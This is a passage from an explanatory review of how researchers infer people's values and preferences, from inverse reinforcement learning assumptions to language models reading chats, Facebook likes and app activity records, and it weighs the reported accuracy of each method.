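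A perfectly accurate model of a person only mimics them, mistakes included. To make better decisions than the person does, a system also needs a model of their mistakes, which specifies which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" and doubts that it would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but accuracy can't show whether an error model is right, because different error models can predict the same behaviour.

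He is concerned with AI systems that have to outperform human experts. His argument is not an objection to mimicking people in order to predict their survey answers, but it does apply to an agent that negotiates for someone who would rather it did not repeat their lapses.

Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another, as the Pittsburgh taxi drivers did. He doubts they could work for running a company or designing a city, where decisions have much wider consequences.

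He also suspects that cognitive science may eventually show that the question was never well defined. This could be true if, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues, people construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than having them ready-made. In that case, Leo may value both health and comfort without having a settled preference between a run and two more hours in bed.

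### Stating the assumptions openly

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that researchers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which cannot come from observation alone. One example is that people don't set alarms for no reason. Another is the assumption, in Evans and colleagues' model of temptation, that giving in to the doughnut is a lapse rather than a change of mind.

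This approach works if its assumptions are correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong the assumptions can be before the inferred rewards become unreliable. Under noisy rationality, a wrong value for the reliability parameter b is harmless, because it only scales the rewards and doesn't change how they rank courses of action. Any other departure from the model can change that ranking. If a researcher only needs to identify the best course of action, the model can be wrong in more ways, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in each situation. Leo would fail to meet even this condition if he really wants to run, because he stays in bed every morning.

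Mistakes about how people weigh the future can do much more damage. Suppose Leo's neighbour Nadia runs every morning, and that staying in bed is worth 0 to her. The table compares two explanations.

| | Effort now, benefit later | Delight now, misery later |
|---|---|---|
| Reward today | −1 | 89 |
| Reward tomorrow | 2 | −98 |
| Total if tomorrow counts 90% as much as today | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total if tomorrow counts 95% as much | 0.9 | −4.1 |
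| Total if tomorrow's effects never arrive | −1 | 89 |

If tomorrow counts 90% as much as today to Nadia, the two explanations make identical predictions, even if her choices are noisy. But if she becomes slightly more patient, the second predicts that she will usually stay in bed. The explanations also make different predictions about whether she would run if running had no effect on the next day.

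Two different sets of rewards can produce the same behaviour because a researcher can add any amount to the reward for reaching a situation and take it back afterwards, adjusting for the delay. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that Nadia's behaviour can't reveal whether the rewards contain such a shift, even if the researcher knows exactly how she weighs the future and what her actions lead to. Skalse and Abate show that this does no harm as long as the researcher uses the rewards in the setting where they were learned. If the weight on the future or the effects of actions change even slightly, none of the standard models can guarantee that the rewards will still identify the best course of action.

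Those are worst-case results, and most people would find the second explanation of Nadia's behaviour absurd. A researcher can rule it out by assuming that a morning run doesn't cause such extreme delight or misery, which is another normative assumption but a fairly safe one. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but more accurate models reduced them. Improving an error model can therefore help even if the model remains imperfect.

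A researcher can sometimes safely assume what a person wants and use that to infer what the person believes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a server in a game such as tennis who receives a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. If the researcher assumes this goal and places some restrictions on what the server might believe, the choice of serves reveals which serves the server believes work. Few decisions outside sport have such an obvious goal.

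Assumptions about attention also matter. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that a person may choose almost at random between two options because they are about equally good, or because the difference is hard to notice. The noisy-choice model treats both cases as a weak preference. In an everyday version of one of Xing's examples, flat A is better than flat B, and B is better than C. A's advantages are buried in the lease, but anyone can see that B is nicer than C.

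| Pair | How often the person picks the better flat |
|---|---|
| A or B | 60% |
| A or C | 60% |
| B or C | 88% |

In every pair, the person usually picks the option they value more. But if each pair comes up equally often, the standard model ranks B first, because B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%. Collecting more choices of the same kind would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong ranking. Xing proves that, without further assumptions, researchers can't use choices alone to separate what people value from what they notice and what they pick by default.

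Xing also found signs of this problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The votes contain cycles that no single set of scores can reproduce, and chance does not fully explain them. Differences in taste among the many voters could also produce such cycles. In a separate perceptual task, response times and eye movements gave information that the choices did not, so recording how people choose, as well as what they choose, may help.

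### Asking people about their mistakes

Even if Leo said he wished he got up, that would not settle what he values, because speaking is also behaviour and the theorem covers it. An anti-greedy Leo, who always chooses the action with the lowest reward, would say exactly the same thing. To take him at his word, a researcher has to assume that what he says calmly about his mistakes is better evidence of his values than what he does at six in the morning. Most people would accept that assumption, but Mindermann and Armstrong warn that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

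Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested whether people's corrections improve a model of their preferences. In one experiment, 450 people each made 20 choices between responses to moral dilemmas, and in another, 449 people each made 20 choices between films. The model described preferences along ten dimensions, such as privacy and respect for tradition for the dilemmas, or humour and emotional depth for the films. After each choice, some participants saw three of the model's inferences about their preferences and could correct them. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the model's accuracy on choices it had not been given.

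| Type of correction | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each inference | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Change each inference on a five-level scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All of these gains are statistically reliable, while the small loss is compatible with no effect. Participants also liked the summaries of their preferences better when these included their corrections, even in the film group, where the corrections had not improved the predictions. Perhaps people just like descriptions they have edited, or perhaps some described the films they would like to enjoy, then picked the ones they actually enjoy. Scoring predictions of choices doesn't show which explanation is right, and a correction that was true of someone's values but not of their habits would lower the score.

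A more ambitious approach is to look inside the person's brain. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a poker player who calls a bet. She may want the money and think her opponent has a weak hand, or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and think his hand is strong. If she were a computer program, reading the code might show whether she judged his hand from the cards or from his confidence, and therefore which outcome she wanted. But this works only if the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean, and a brain has no such labels. In practice, watching her play other hands would probably show which outcome she wanted, because observers already assume a great deal about how people behave.

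### Assumptions learned from human writing

People judge one another's mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong take this agreement as evidence that people share normative assumptions. If those assumptions also shape what people write, a language model trained on that writing may have absorbed them without anyone stating them explicitly.

Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that the student likes small classes, not that they prefer names near the start of the alphabet. Nothing in a standard preference model favours either explanation, but a language model asked to explain the choice usually gives sensible reasons. The researchers used such reasons to create their ten dimensions. A preference model restricted to these dimensions predicted unseen choices better than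 one restricted to ten random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

Random dimensions are easy to beat, though. The researchers also compared the language model's dimensions with ten chosen by a purely statistical method, which picks out the main ways the options differ. The language model's dimensions did better for dilemmas but only about as well for films, so the evidence that the model contributed some understanding of human motives is stronger for dilemmas.

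*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared several language models with people. When the models inferred preferences from someone's choices, their conclusions correlated strongly with people's. But the models predicted people's choices poorly because they expected too much rationality. People tend to make the same mistake about one another, so a simulation built on such a model might interpret Leo much as his friends do and wrongly predict that he will go for his run.

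In other cases, the models did not reason as people do. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) told GPT-4o that people had chosen 28 "Tenits" over 26 "Tanas", two made-up currencies. The natural explanation is that they wanted the larger amount. In every run, the model concluded that people preferred Tenits as a currency, and then strongly favoured options in Tenits when making its own choices.

GPT-4o and the models that Liu and colleagues tested date from 2024, and newer models may well avoid these errors. But when people disagree, no model can match everyone's judgement. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Nearly everyone would agree that Leo wants to run, but people are much less likely to agree on whether a colleague who works every weekend is ambitious, afraid of losing the job or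 avoiding something at home.

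## Inferring values from writing and conversation

People who write about their lives often mention how they felt about something they did and their reasons for doing it, which a record of purchases doesn't contain. Researchers first looked for values in such writing by counting words. More recently, they have given the text to language models.

### Counting words

In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) recruited 767 people online and gave them three tasks in random order. Participants wrote for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, wrote for at least another six about everything they had done in the past week, and completed Schwartz's older questionnaire, which asks how important 57 items are as guiding principles.

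The researchers used software to find clusters of words that tended to appear in the same essays, rather than starting from a list of values. They treated each cluster as a theme. For example, "God", "church" and "Bible" belonged to a faith theme, and "work", "hard" and "goal" to a work theme. The values essays produced 16 themes, and the essays about the past week produced 27, including chores, gaming and pet care. A person's score on a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

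These scores agreed only weakly with the questionnaire. People who used more religious words tended to score higher on tradition and lower on self-direction, and people who used more words about honesty tended to score higher on benevolence. But the researchers counted any correlation of 0.1 or more, and at 0.1 one score accounts for only 1% of the variation in the other. Most pairs fell below that threshold. Noise in the questionnaire can explain only part of the weak agreement, since Schwartz's two questionnaires agree much better with each other.

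The essays tracked behaviour better than the questionnaire did. Themes from the values essays correlated at 0.1 or more with 14 of the 27 themes from the past week, while the questionnaire's values did so with only 6. The essays' 16 themes had more chances to correlate than the questionnaire's 10 values, but luck alone would produce only two or three correlations of that size for the essays and one or two for the questionnaire.

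A more serious problem is that the values and the behaviour both came from essays by the same person. Someone who enjoys writing about their children will probably do so in both, whatever guides their decisions. This gives the values inferred from essays an advantage over those measured by the questionnaire. The behaviour was also self-reported. A correlation of 0.1 is of little use for predicting what one person will do.

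Word counts also don't capture what a word means in its sentence. Boyd and colleagues print an 84-word essay by a "Participant Z", who scores 4.76% for work, against an average of 1.10%. That score equals four words, and the essay contains exactly four of the words listed as examples of the theme: "work" once, "hard" once and "best" twice. One "best" is in a remark about keeping a positive attitude and the other is in "hoping for the best", so about half of the score probably reflects optimism rather than work.

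The researchers then applied their word lists to the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users. For the 1,260 who had also taken the questionnaire, the word lists agreed with their answers even less than before. The value words correlated with many other topics in the posts. The researchers had removed the value words from the lists for those topics, but someone who posts about church will use many religious words, so a correlation between two sets of religious words is weak evidence about behaviour.

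*Whose Values?* (2025) describes how methods for detecting values in text developed. In 2020 researchers published a dictionary of words for Schwartz's values. Van der Meer and colleagues later trained a model to detect values in Reddit comments, and used it to build profiles of 19,000 users from 11.4 million comments. Users with less similar profiles tended to disagree more. Using a 2024 model that also judges whether a post supports or opposes a value, researchers found strong opposition to conformity in a forum for vegans. Counting words can't distinguish support from opposition, because "I love rules" and "I hate rules" both mention rules.

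### Inferring values from a month of chat

Language models can use context that word counts miss. Yun and colleagues tested whether a model could infer people's values from casual conversation, using a procedure called the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT). Twenty people in their twenties chatted with "Day", a chatbot told to act as a curious friend. Its instructions did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages over 24 days. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read each person's chats and filled in the 57-portrait questionnaire on their behalf, giving a reason for each answer.

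The model's answer matched the participant's own 30.1% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 63.6% of the time. Random guesses would match 17% of the time and come within a point at most half the time. The study does not give a harder baseline, such as the group's average answer to each question. Across the values, the model's scores and the participants' had a rank correlation of about 0.58, but a model could achieve much of that correlation by scoring everyone as caring more about their friends than about power, as most people do.

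Weighted kappa is a better guide. It measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, given how often each side uses each answer, and penalises large misses more than small ones. A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The average over the 19 values was 0.25.

| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
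| Tradition | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Power through wealth | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Security of society | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Self-direction in thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The last row shows that predictions can be close without distinguishing between people. On independence of thought, the model was within a point three-quarters of the time but no better than chance at telling who valued it more. This is partly because participants' answers to the three portraits for this value were barely consistent with one another.

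Overall, the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect it picked up this bias from its training data. The conversations may have contributed too, since only 6.3% of the topics concerned culture, compared with 23.4% for people and 22.0% for lifestyle. One participant rated the security of his country 5 out of 6. The model gave it a 2 on the grounds that he never thought about it, but the subject had never come up.

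The model also made too much of small details. One participant rated being wealthy a 5, but the model chose 2, citing among other things a cheap kebab he had enjoyed. The same method sometimes worked well, though. For another participant, the model correctly gave national security a 5 by combining his love of strategy games, his reading about AI risks and his plans for law school.

### Why being convinced is weaker evidence

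By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. By then they had spent up to two hours looking at the model's portraits of them and reading its explanations, which can change the opinions the portraits are meant to describe. When the man who had rated his country's security a 5 read the model's reasoning, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The reasoning may have corrected a careless answer or talked him out of something he values, and his agreement fits both explanations. Comparing a prediction with an answer he had already given avoids this problem, because he can't adjust that answer to fit.

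Participants were less impressed by the model's estimates when they didn't know which chart was which. When the 20 participants compared unlabelled charts of their own questionnaire scores and the model's estimates, 15 chose the questionnaire chart as the better picture of their values.

In another blind test, participants rated how much answers to questions about wealth, community and personal matters sounded like them. Answers based on their chats averaged between 4.8 and 5 out of 6. But answers based on randomly generated values still averaged between 3.3 and 3.7, and some participants said these were general enough to suit almost anyone. The ratings also mixed content with style, so an answer could score well by copying someone's phrasing while getting their opinion wrong.

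*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between how accurate a profile feels to the person it describes and how accurate it is. Each of 33 participants had 20 short chats with a language model and then took a standard questionnaire, both measuring the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Scores from the chats and the questionnaire correlated at between 0.38 (agreeableness) and 0.58 (extraversion), so the two often gave noticeably different pictures of the same person. Yet participants rated both as about equally accurate, at around 4 out of 5. With only 33 people, the study could have missed a modest preference for one profile, but participants' approval was clearly not a sensitive test of which was right.

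Correct predictions also have limits here, because they only predict what people report about themselves. After reading the model's reasoning, several participants in Yun and colleagues' study realised that they had misunderstood a question. Another participant rated caring for nature a 5, while the model gave it a 2, and she conceded that she cared about nature but did little for it. A mismatch can therefore mean that the model was wrong about the person, that the person misunderstood the question, or that the two ratings measured different things.

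### Reading the person or repeating typical answers

A model can also predict someone's answers fairly well while making almost no use of what they wrote. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this. They gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked the models to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. Each Big Five trait gets a score from 1 to 5, which is the average of the answers to its 12 items. The questionnaire measures traits rather than values, but the same problem can arise with values.

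The researchers compared the models' errors with those of two methods that use no posts. One draws a score at random from the distribution in an online survey of more than 130,000 people. The other has the same model fill in the questionnaire without any text, which gives its default answers. If the model is learning something about the author from the posts, its errors should be smaller than those of both methods.

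| Average error in points | With posts | Same model without posts | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, openness | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Gemma, openness | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, agreeableness | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 0.68 | 1.33 | 0.75 |

Llama answered the whole questionnaire at once in these runs, while the other two models answered one item at a time. Gemma easily beat the random draw on openness, but it did slightly better without the posts. Llama improved a lot on agreeableness, mostly because its default answers were so bad. Mistral, the fourth model, had an error of only 0.54 on that trait without any posts. GPT-4 improved with the posts on both traits, but by less than a tenth of a point.

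Beating a random draw is also fairly easy. If scores follow a bell curve, always guessing the average gives an error about 29% smaller than drawing at random from the same curve.

The researchers then looked separately at people with low, middle and high scores. GPT-4's error on openness was 0.50 overall, but about 0.2 for the top quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the bottom quarter. The random draw did better than GPT-4 for the bottom quarter. Half of these Facebook users scored at least 4.25 out of 5 on openness, so a model that rates nearly everyone as very open will be about right for most of them and badly wrong about the rest.

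Most of the models had similar trouble at one end of the scale or the other. The clearest exception was GPT-4 on agreeableness, where the posts improved its predictions for low scorers. Guessing close to the average keeps the overall error low, but it is inaccurate for unusual people, for whom an individual simulation would add the most beyond what is known about people in general.

The researchers also tested the models with each person's true trait scores instead of posts. With these scores, GPT-4 gave fairly faithful answers for extraversion and neuroticism, even for people at the extremes. The other models still gave overly typical answers for many people, so besides having difficulty reading the posts, they could not reliably turn a correct description of someone into that person's answers.

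Longer text did not reliably help either. The researchers fed GPT-4 the six longest sets of posts a piece at a time, and tried all four models on one of them. As the text grew, the errors sometimes fell, sometimes rose and sometimes hardly changed. Six people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and most of the 125 people had written little. The average was 867 words, and Di Cursi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that very stable estimates may take around 5,000. All four models are now old, and the researchers expect that newer ones may handle long texts better.

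Di Cursi and colleagues chose not to report correlations, so their results don't show whether the models at least ranked people in the right order. Other studies suggest that such rankings are only weakly accurate. Matšenas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Peters and Matz in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred traits from Facebook posts, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.33. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of at most 0.26 for interview transcripts, and asking the models to reason step by step barely helped.

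*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025) reports a maximum correlation of 0.27 for 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. It shares an author with the study by Zhu and colleagues, so the two results may not be fully independent. It also measured the five traits with only ten questions, and the noise in such a short questionnaire would lower any correlation.

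Matšenas and colleagues found the higher figures of 0.38 to 0.58 in chats built around questions chosen to bring out each trait, such as how someone had handled a recent mistake. Asking the right questions may therefore help more than collecting more text, although the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Different values with different people

All these methods produce one profile per person. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) instead built a separate profile for each of a person's relationships. Eighteen people contributed 79 chat logs from WhatsApp, Slack, Discord and iMessage, each log covering their chats with one person or group. The researchers split each log into conversations at every two-hour gap. A language model then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly the participant expressed each of Schwartz's ten values in each conversation.

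The model could also answer "no data". In early trials without that option, it gave low ratings to values nobody had discussed, much as Yun and colleagues' model did with national security.

Some conversations reveal more than others, so the researchers used a weighted average. The model scored each conversation from 0 to 100 for how much it revealed about the person's values overall (insight), and each rating from 0 to 100 for how clearly the value came through (confidence):

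weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight ÷ 100) × (confidence ÷ 100)

An argument about whether to quit a job, with an insight score of 90 and a confidence score of 80 for self-direction, gets a weight of 0.74. A chat about train times, with an insight score of 5 and a confidence score of 20, gets a weight of 0.05, so it hardly affects the profile.

To check whether the profiles really differed, the researchers built them from 70% of the conversations and used them to guess which relationship each remaining conversation came from. They guessed correctly 36.8% of the time, against 23.0% by chance, and beat chance for 16 of the 18 participants. The profiles therefore did differ, but not enough to match most single conversations to the right relationship.

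Before seeing any results, participants also rated statements of the form "I show more achievement towards this person than towards that one". When they took a side, it matched the model's 71.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This was a stronger test than asking whether a finished profile looked right, because participants hadn't yet seen an explanation. But the researchers asked only about the largest differences they had found for each person, so the figure doesn't apply to subtler ones.

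One participant had led one group project and been an ordinary member of another. His messages scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in the project he led than in the other. A simulation that pooled the two sets of messages would predict moderate levels of both values in each project and be wrong both times. Another participant's messages to a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible scored high on achievement, which may reflect the group's purpose more than his own values.

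Such differences are consistent with people having general values, because a situation can determine which values they have reason to express. Koo and colleagues call what they measure "demonstrated values" and do not treat any one profile as more authentic than the others. One participant said he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested. Another found that the profile from his longest relationship came closest to his questionnaire scores, perhaps because that relationship covered more of his life.

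Which profile a simulation should use depends on the task. Drafting a message to someone's boss requires a profile of how that person behaves with their boss. Predicting their vote requires a more general profile, but an average over all their messages will mostly reflect how they behave with the people they text most.

### What writing leaves out

The sociologist Erving Goffman compared social life to a performance in which people present a different "front" to each audience. Writing gives them more control over that front because they can revise a message before sending it. The essays Boyd and colleagues collected also had an audience, and people may well describe the values they are proud of when researchers ask about their deepest ones. Questionnaires have the same problem, and one of Yun and colleagues' participants thought that people answer them in ways that make themselves feel better.

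Before interviewing participants, Yun and colleagues asked them whether reading all of a stranger's private messages would be enough to know that person well. Eight said yes, four said no and eight gave mixed answers. One who gave a mixed answer, a historian who reads dead people's letters for a living, said that reading them creates a feeling of knowing someone, but that historians have to treat that feeling with caution.

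The meaning of a message also often depends on context outside it. In Koo and colleagues' study, what looked like threats and religious language in one chat came from silly photos and a running joke about *The Exorcist*. The model gave another participant a low score for universalism because it took a joke to his mother literally. A third participant said that he and a close friend showed affection by teasing, and that their friendship would be better if they were less benevolent to each other. A model that takes such teasing literally will mistake affection for unkindness.

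Some of a person's most important conversations are never written down. One participant texted his friends but phoned his father about anything that mattered, and others talked mainly in person or over voice chat. Several people in the early trials also withheld chats they considered too private. Close friends and relatives leave much unsaid because they already know it. A devout family may rarely need to discuss whether religion matters, so their messages could contain less evidence of valuing tradition than those of someone who has just begun to doubt.

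More messages of the same kind won't fill these gaps. A researcher can leave the missing values blank, as Koo and colleagues did, or ask the person about them. A simulation that has to produce an answer anyway can only base it on the person's other values or on what people in general think, and the answer can be written in the person's own style with nothing to mark it as a guess.

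## Inferring preferences from clicks, purchases and other activity records

People seldom think about the records they leave by scrolling, searching and shopping, so these records contain less self-presentation than essays and chats. Researchers first used activity records on a large scale to predict personality traits, and more recently to predict what a person will do next.

### Predicting traits from Facebook likes

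Facebook users can press a "like" button on photos, books, sports teams, websites and much else. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) studied the likes of more than 58,000 volunteers who also gave demographic details and took psychological tests. The volunteers had an average of 170 likes each, according to course slides from EPFL, a Swiss university.

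The data form a table with a row for each person and a column for each of about 55,000 things they could have liked. A cell is 1 if the person liked the thing and 0 if not. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* explains that the researchers compressed these columns into 100 components, each a weighted mixture of likes. They then used regression to estimate how the components relate to each trait or attribute.

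Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model picked out the Democrat 85% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In the same kind of test, it told gay from heterosexual men 88% of the time and African Americans from white Americans 95% of the time. Labelling people one at a time is harder. If there were equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and their scores followed bell curves of the same width, the model would label about 77% of them correctly.

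For openness, the predictions from likes were nearly as accurate as using someone's result on a standard personality test to predict their result on a retest. But a like can help predict a trait without expressing it. If a band's fans are unusually open to experience, liking the band raises a person's predicted openness, even if they like it for an unrelated reason.

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou et al., 2015) compared personality predictions from Facebook likes with the judgements of people who knew the volunteers. The sample included 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for ratings by their Facebook friends. Spouses' ratings were about as accurate as the computer's, according to The Stanford Daily's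 *Researchers find computers are better predictors of personality than friends, family* (2015).

The computer had an advantage over the friends because it had learned from thousands of other people's questionnaires. It used LASSO regression, which gives a weight of zero to most predictors that don't help. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* adds that the researchers used ten-fold cross-validation. They split the volunteers into ten groups and predicted each group's traits with a model fitted to the other nine, so the model never learned from the answers it had to predict. The method requires a large sample of people who have supplied both likes and questionnaires.

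Because questionnaire scores are self-reports, Youyou and colleagues also looked at outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's personality scores predicted these better than the friends' ratings did, and sometimes better than the volunteers' own scores. This may be because Likes also reveal age and sex, which help to predict health and substance use independently of personality, rather than because the computer was measuring personality more accurately.

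Later studies mostly found weaker predictions. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues in which the correlations between traits and predictions from social media ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. At 0.40, the predictions account for only 16% of the variation between people. Marengo and Montag found an average correlation of about 0.3 in a second meta-analysis. There is some evidence that heavy users of social networks are more open, conscientious and extraverted online than offline, so a model trained on their online activity may describe only part of their lives.

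### Predicting the next action

Knowing that someone is extraverted is little help in predicting which video they will watch tonight. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, tested whether language models could predict such specific actions. Their benchmark, OmniBehavior, uses records from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with live streams, shopping and search that has more than 400 million daily users. The records cover everything that 200 users did on the app from September to November 2025, except for some noise and harmful content that the researchers removed. They contain 2.12 million interactions of 22 kinds.

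Each of the benchmark's 6,000 tasks gives a model a user's profile, their past behaviour and a situation, such as a video or product. The model predicts whether the user liked the video or bought the product, how long they watched, or what they wrote to customer service.

Plain accuracy works badly for rare actions. Suppose a user likes 10 videos out of 100. A model that always predicts "no like" is right 90% of the time but never finds a single like. Another model predicts 20 likes and gets 6 of them right. It is right only 82% of the time, but it has learned something. The benchmark therefore uses the F1 score:

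F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of predicted likes that were real, here 6 out of 20, or 0.3. Recall is the share of real likes that the model found, here 6 out of 10, or 0.6. This gives an F1 of 0.4, while the model that never predicts a like scores 0.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the 11 language models. Three people with engineering degrees also made predictions from the same kind of records, on a sample of the tasks.

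| What they predicted | Claude Opus 4.5 | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Actions on videos, such as likes | 33.1 | 50.2 |
| Time spent watching | 64.2 | 68.8 |
| Actions during live streams | 31.7 | 46.8 |
| Responses to advertisements | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| Shopping actions | 30.0 | 41.5 |
| Messages to customer service | 57.2 | 74.6 |
| Average | 44.6 | 56.1 |

Claude's average of 44.6% combines F1 scores, errors in viewing time and another language model's ratings of the messages, so it is not the percentage of behaviour that Claude predicted correctly. The human score is not an upper limit on performance, because the annotators often missed relevant evidence in the long records. There is also no equivalent of retest agreement, because a user cannot be put in exactly the same situation twice. The newest models in the comparison date from December 2025, and current ones may well do better.

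The study tested whether a user's history helped by removing it or swapping it for another user's. With the right history, the model Qwen3-235B scored 0.67 at telling actions that happened from those that did not, on a measure where chance is 0.5. It scored 0.52 with no history and 0.49 with another user's. The personal record therefore helped, unlike some of the Facebook posts in Di Cursi and colleagues' study. But part of the benefit may come from seeing how often the person likes videos, whether one in five or one in a thousand. A model can use that rate without knowing anything about the person's tastes.

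Giving the models more history did not reliably improve their predictions, even though older events seemed relevant. Chen, Xu and colleagues traced 180 purchases and similar events back through the records. More than 60% had apparent cues more than three days earlier, and 82% had cues in more than one part of the app. In one case, a user searched for the electronics brand Xiaomi, kept encountering its products and bought one 12 days later. The researchers call these sequences causal chains, but the order of events does not establish that one caused another. Someone who searches for Xiaomi may already have decided to buy a phone, and the researchers did not check how often similar sequences ended without a purchase.

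The simulated users also differed from real ones in ways that an average score does not show. Real users took positive actions, such as liking or buying, less than 10% of the time. Models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated this engagement by 40–60%. Real customers often wrote angrily to customer service, but the simulated ones were mostly neutral or cheerful. The actual gap in tone may be larger, because the records excluded hateful and violent content.

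The simulated users were also too similar to one another. To measure this, the researchers recorded how often each person took each of 19 actions. They divided the typical difference within one person's record by the typical difference between people. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users, which means that one person's behaviour typically varied much less than behaviour differed between people. It was between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated users. The "uniform" simulation of Ana, Ben and Chloe had the same flaw, because it gave everyone the group's average answers.

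Training a model on behaviour may help. *Large Behavior Model* (2026) describes a language model trained on many retail transactions. The model outperformed general-purpose models at tasks such as predicting purchases, completing a shopping basket and predicting who would respond to a promotion. Some errors on OmniBehavior may therefore occur because the models were trained on far more text than purchase records, rather than because the records lack information.

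### From shopping sessions to a persona

In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to infer shoppers' reasons for their purchases, which prediction alone does not require. They used records of Amazon shopping sessions, including the contents of each page, along with interviews with the shoppers, their personality scores and their answers to a shopping survey.

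Their method has five steps:

1. Describe each action in a sentence.
2. Reconstruct the alternatives that the shopper could see on the page.
3. Ask a language model for several beliefs or preferences that could explain the choice.
4. Remove near-duplicates and keep up to 50 varied statements.
5. Combine these into seven competing personas, each a written profile of the shopper's interests, motives, values and circumstances.

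The second step matters because a choice shows only what someone preferred among the available options, as in revealed preference theory. The third step is more speculative. When a shopper picked a "Cashmere Vanilla (Tassel Ceramic)" air freshener from eight versions, the model inferred that they valued "subtle luxury and aesthetic harmony", but they may just have liked the smell of vanilla. The fourth step favours unusual statements over common ones, which could help distinguish one shopper from another but could also give too much weight to a one-off purchase, such as a gift for a nephew.

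The researchers first tested the personas on 985 actions by 15 shoppers. The table shows how often a language model exactly predicted a shopper's next action.

| Information about the shopper | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 19.1% |
| Persona from interviews, surveys and demographics | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Persona inferred from shopping sessions | 11.8% | 25.7% |

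Chen, Lu and colleagues write that both personas did better than no persona on this measure with Opus 4.6, but in their figures the interview-based persona did worse than none. They caution that the inferred persona may have done best because of its format, since it describes particular shopping episodes and the interview-based one is more abstract. Another possible explanation is that the inferred persona contained hints about the actions it was used to predict. This is possible because the researchers do not describe setting aside separate sessions for this test.

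They did set some sessions aside to test predictions of which of 11 product categories a shopper would browse later. For these 27 shoppers, predictions from the personas had an F1 of 0.567, the same as when the language model reasoned step by step from the raw records. The personas were somewhat better at ranking the right categories first. At least one of their top three categories was correct for all 27 shoppers, but always naming the three most popular categories achieved this for 24.

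The comparison with personality scores was less encouraging. On a five-point scale, the method's estimates of the Big Five traits were off by an average of 0.76 points. Giving everyone the published population averages produced an error of 0.84, and giving everyone the average of the study's 46 shoppers produced an error of 0.66. The correlation between the method's estimates and the shoppers' real scores averaged only 0.10, and the margin of error included zero. When the evidence is weak, the method moves its estimates towards population averages, which lowers the error but does not help to distinguish one person from another.

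On 12 questions about shopping attitudes, such as whether people do a lot of research before buying, the personas were 76.6% accurate. If answers were spread evenly over the five options, always choosing the middle one would score 70%. The researchers do not report how well guessing the average answer to each question would have scored. So the personas capture something about how people shop, but the study gives little evidence that they capture what those people value. They were also expensive to build, at about $79 per shopper.

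### When more time means less benefit

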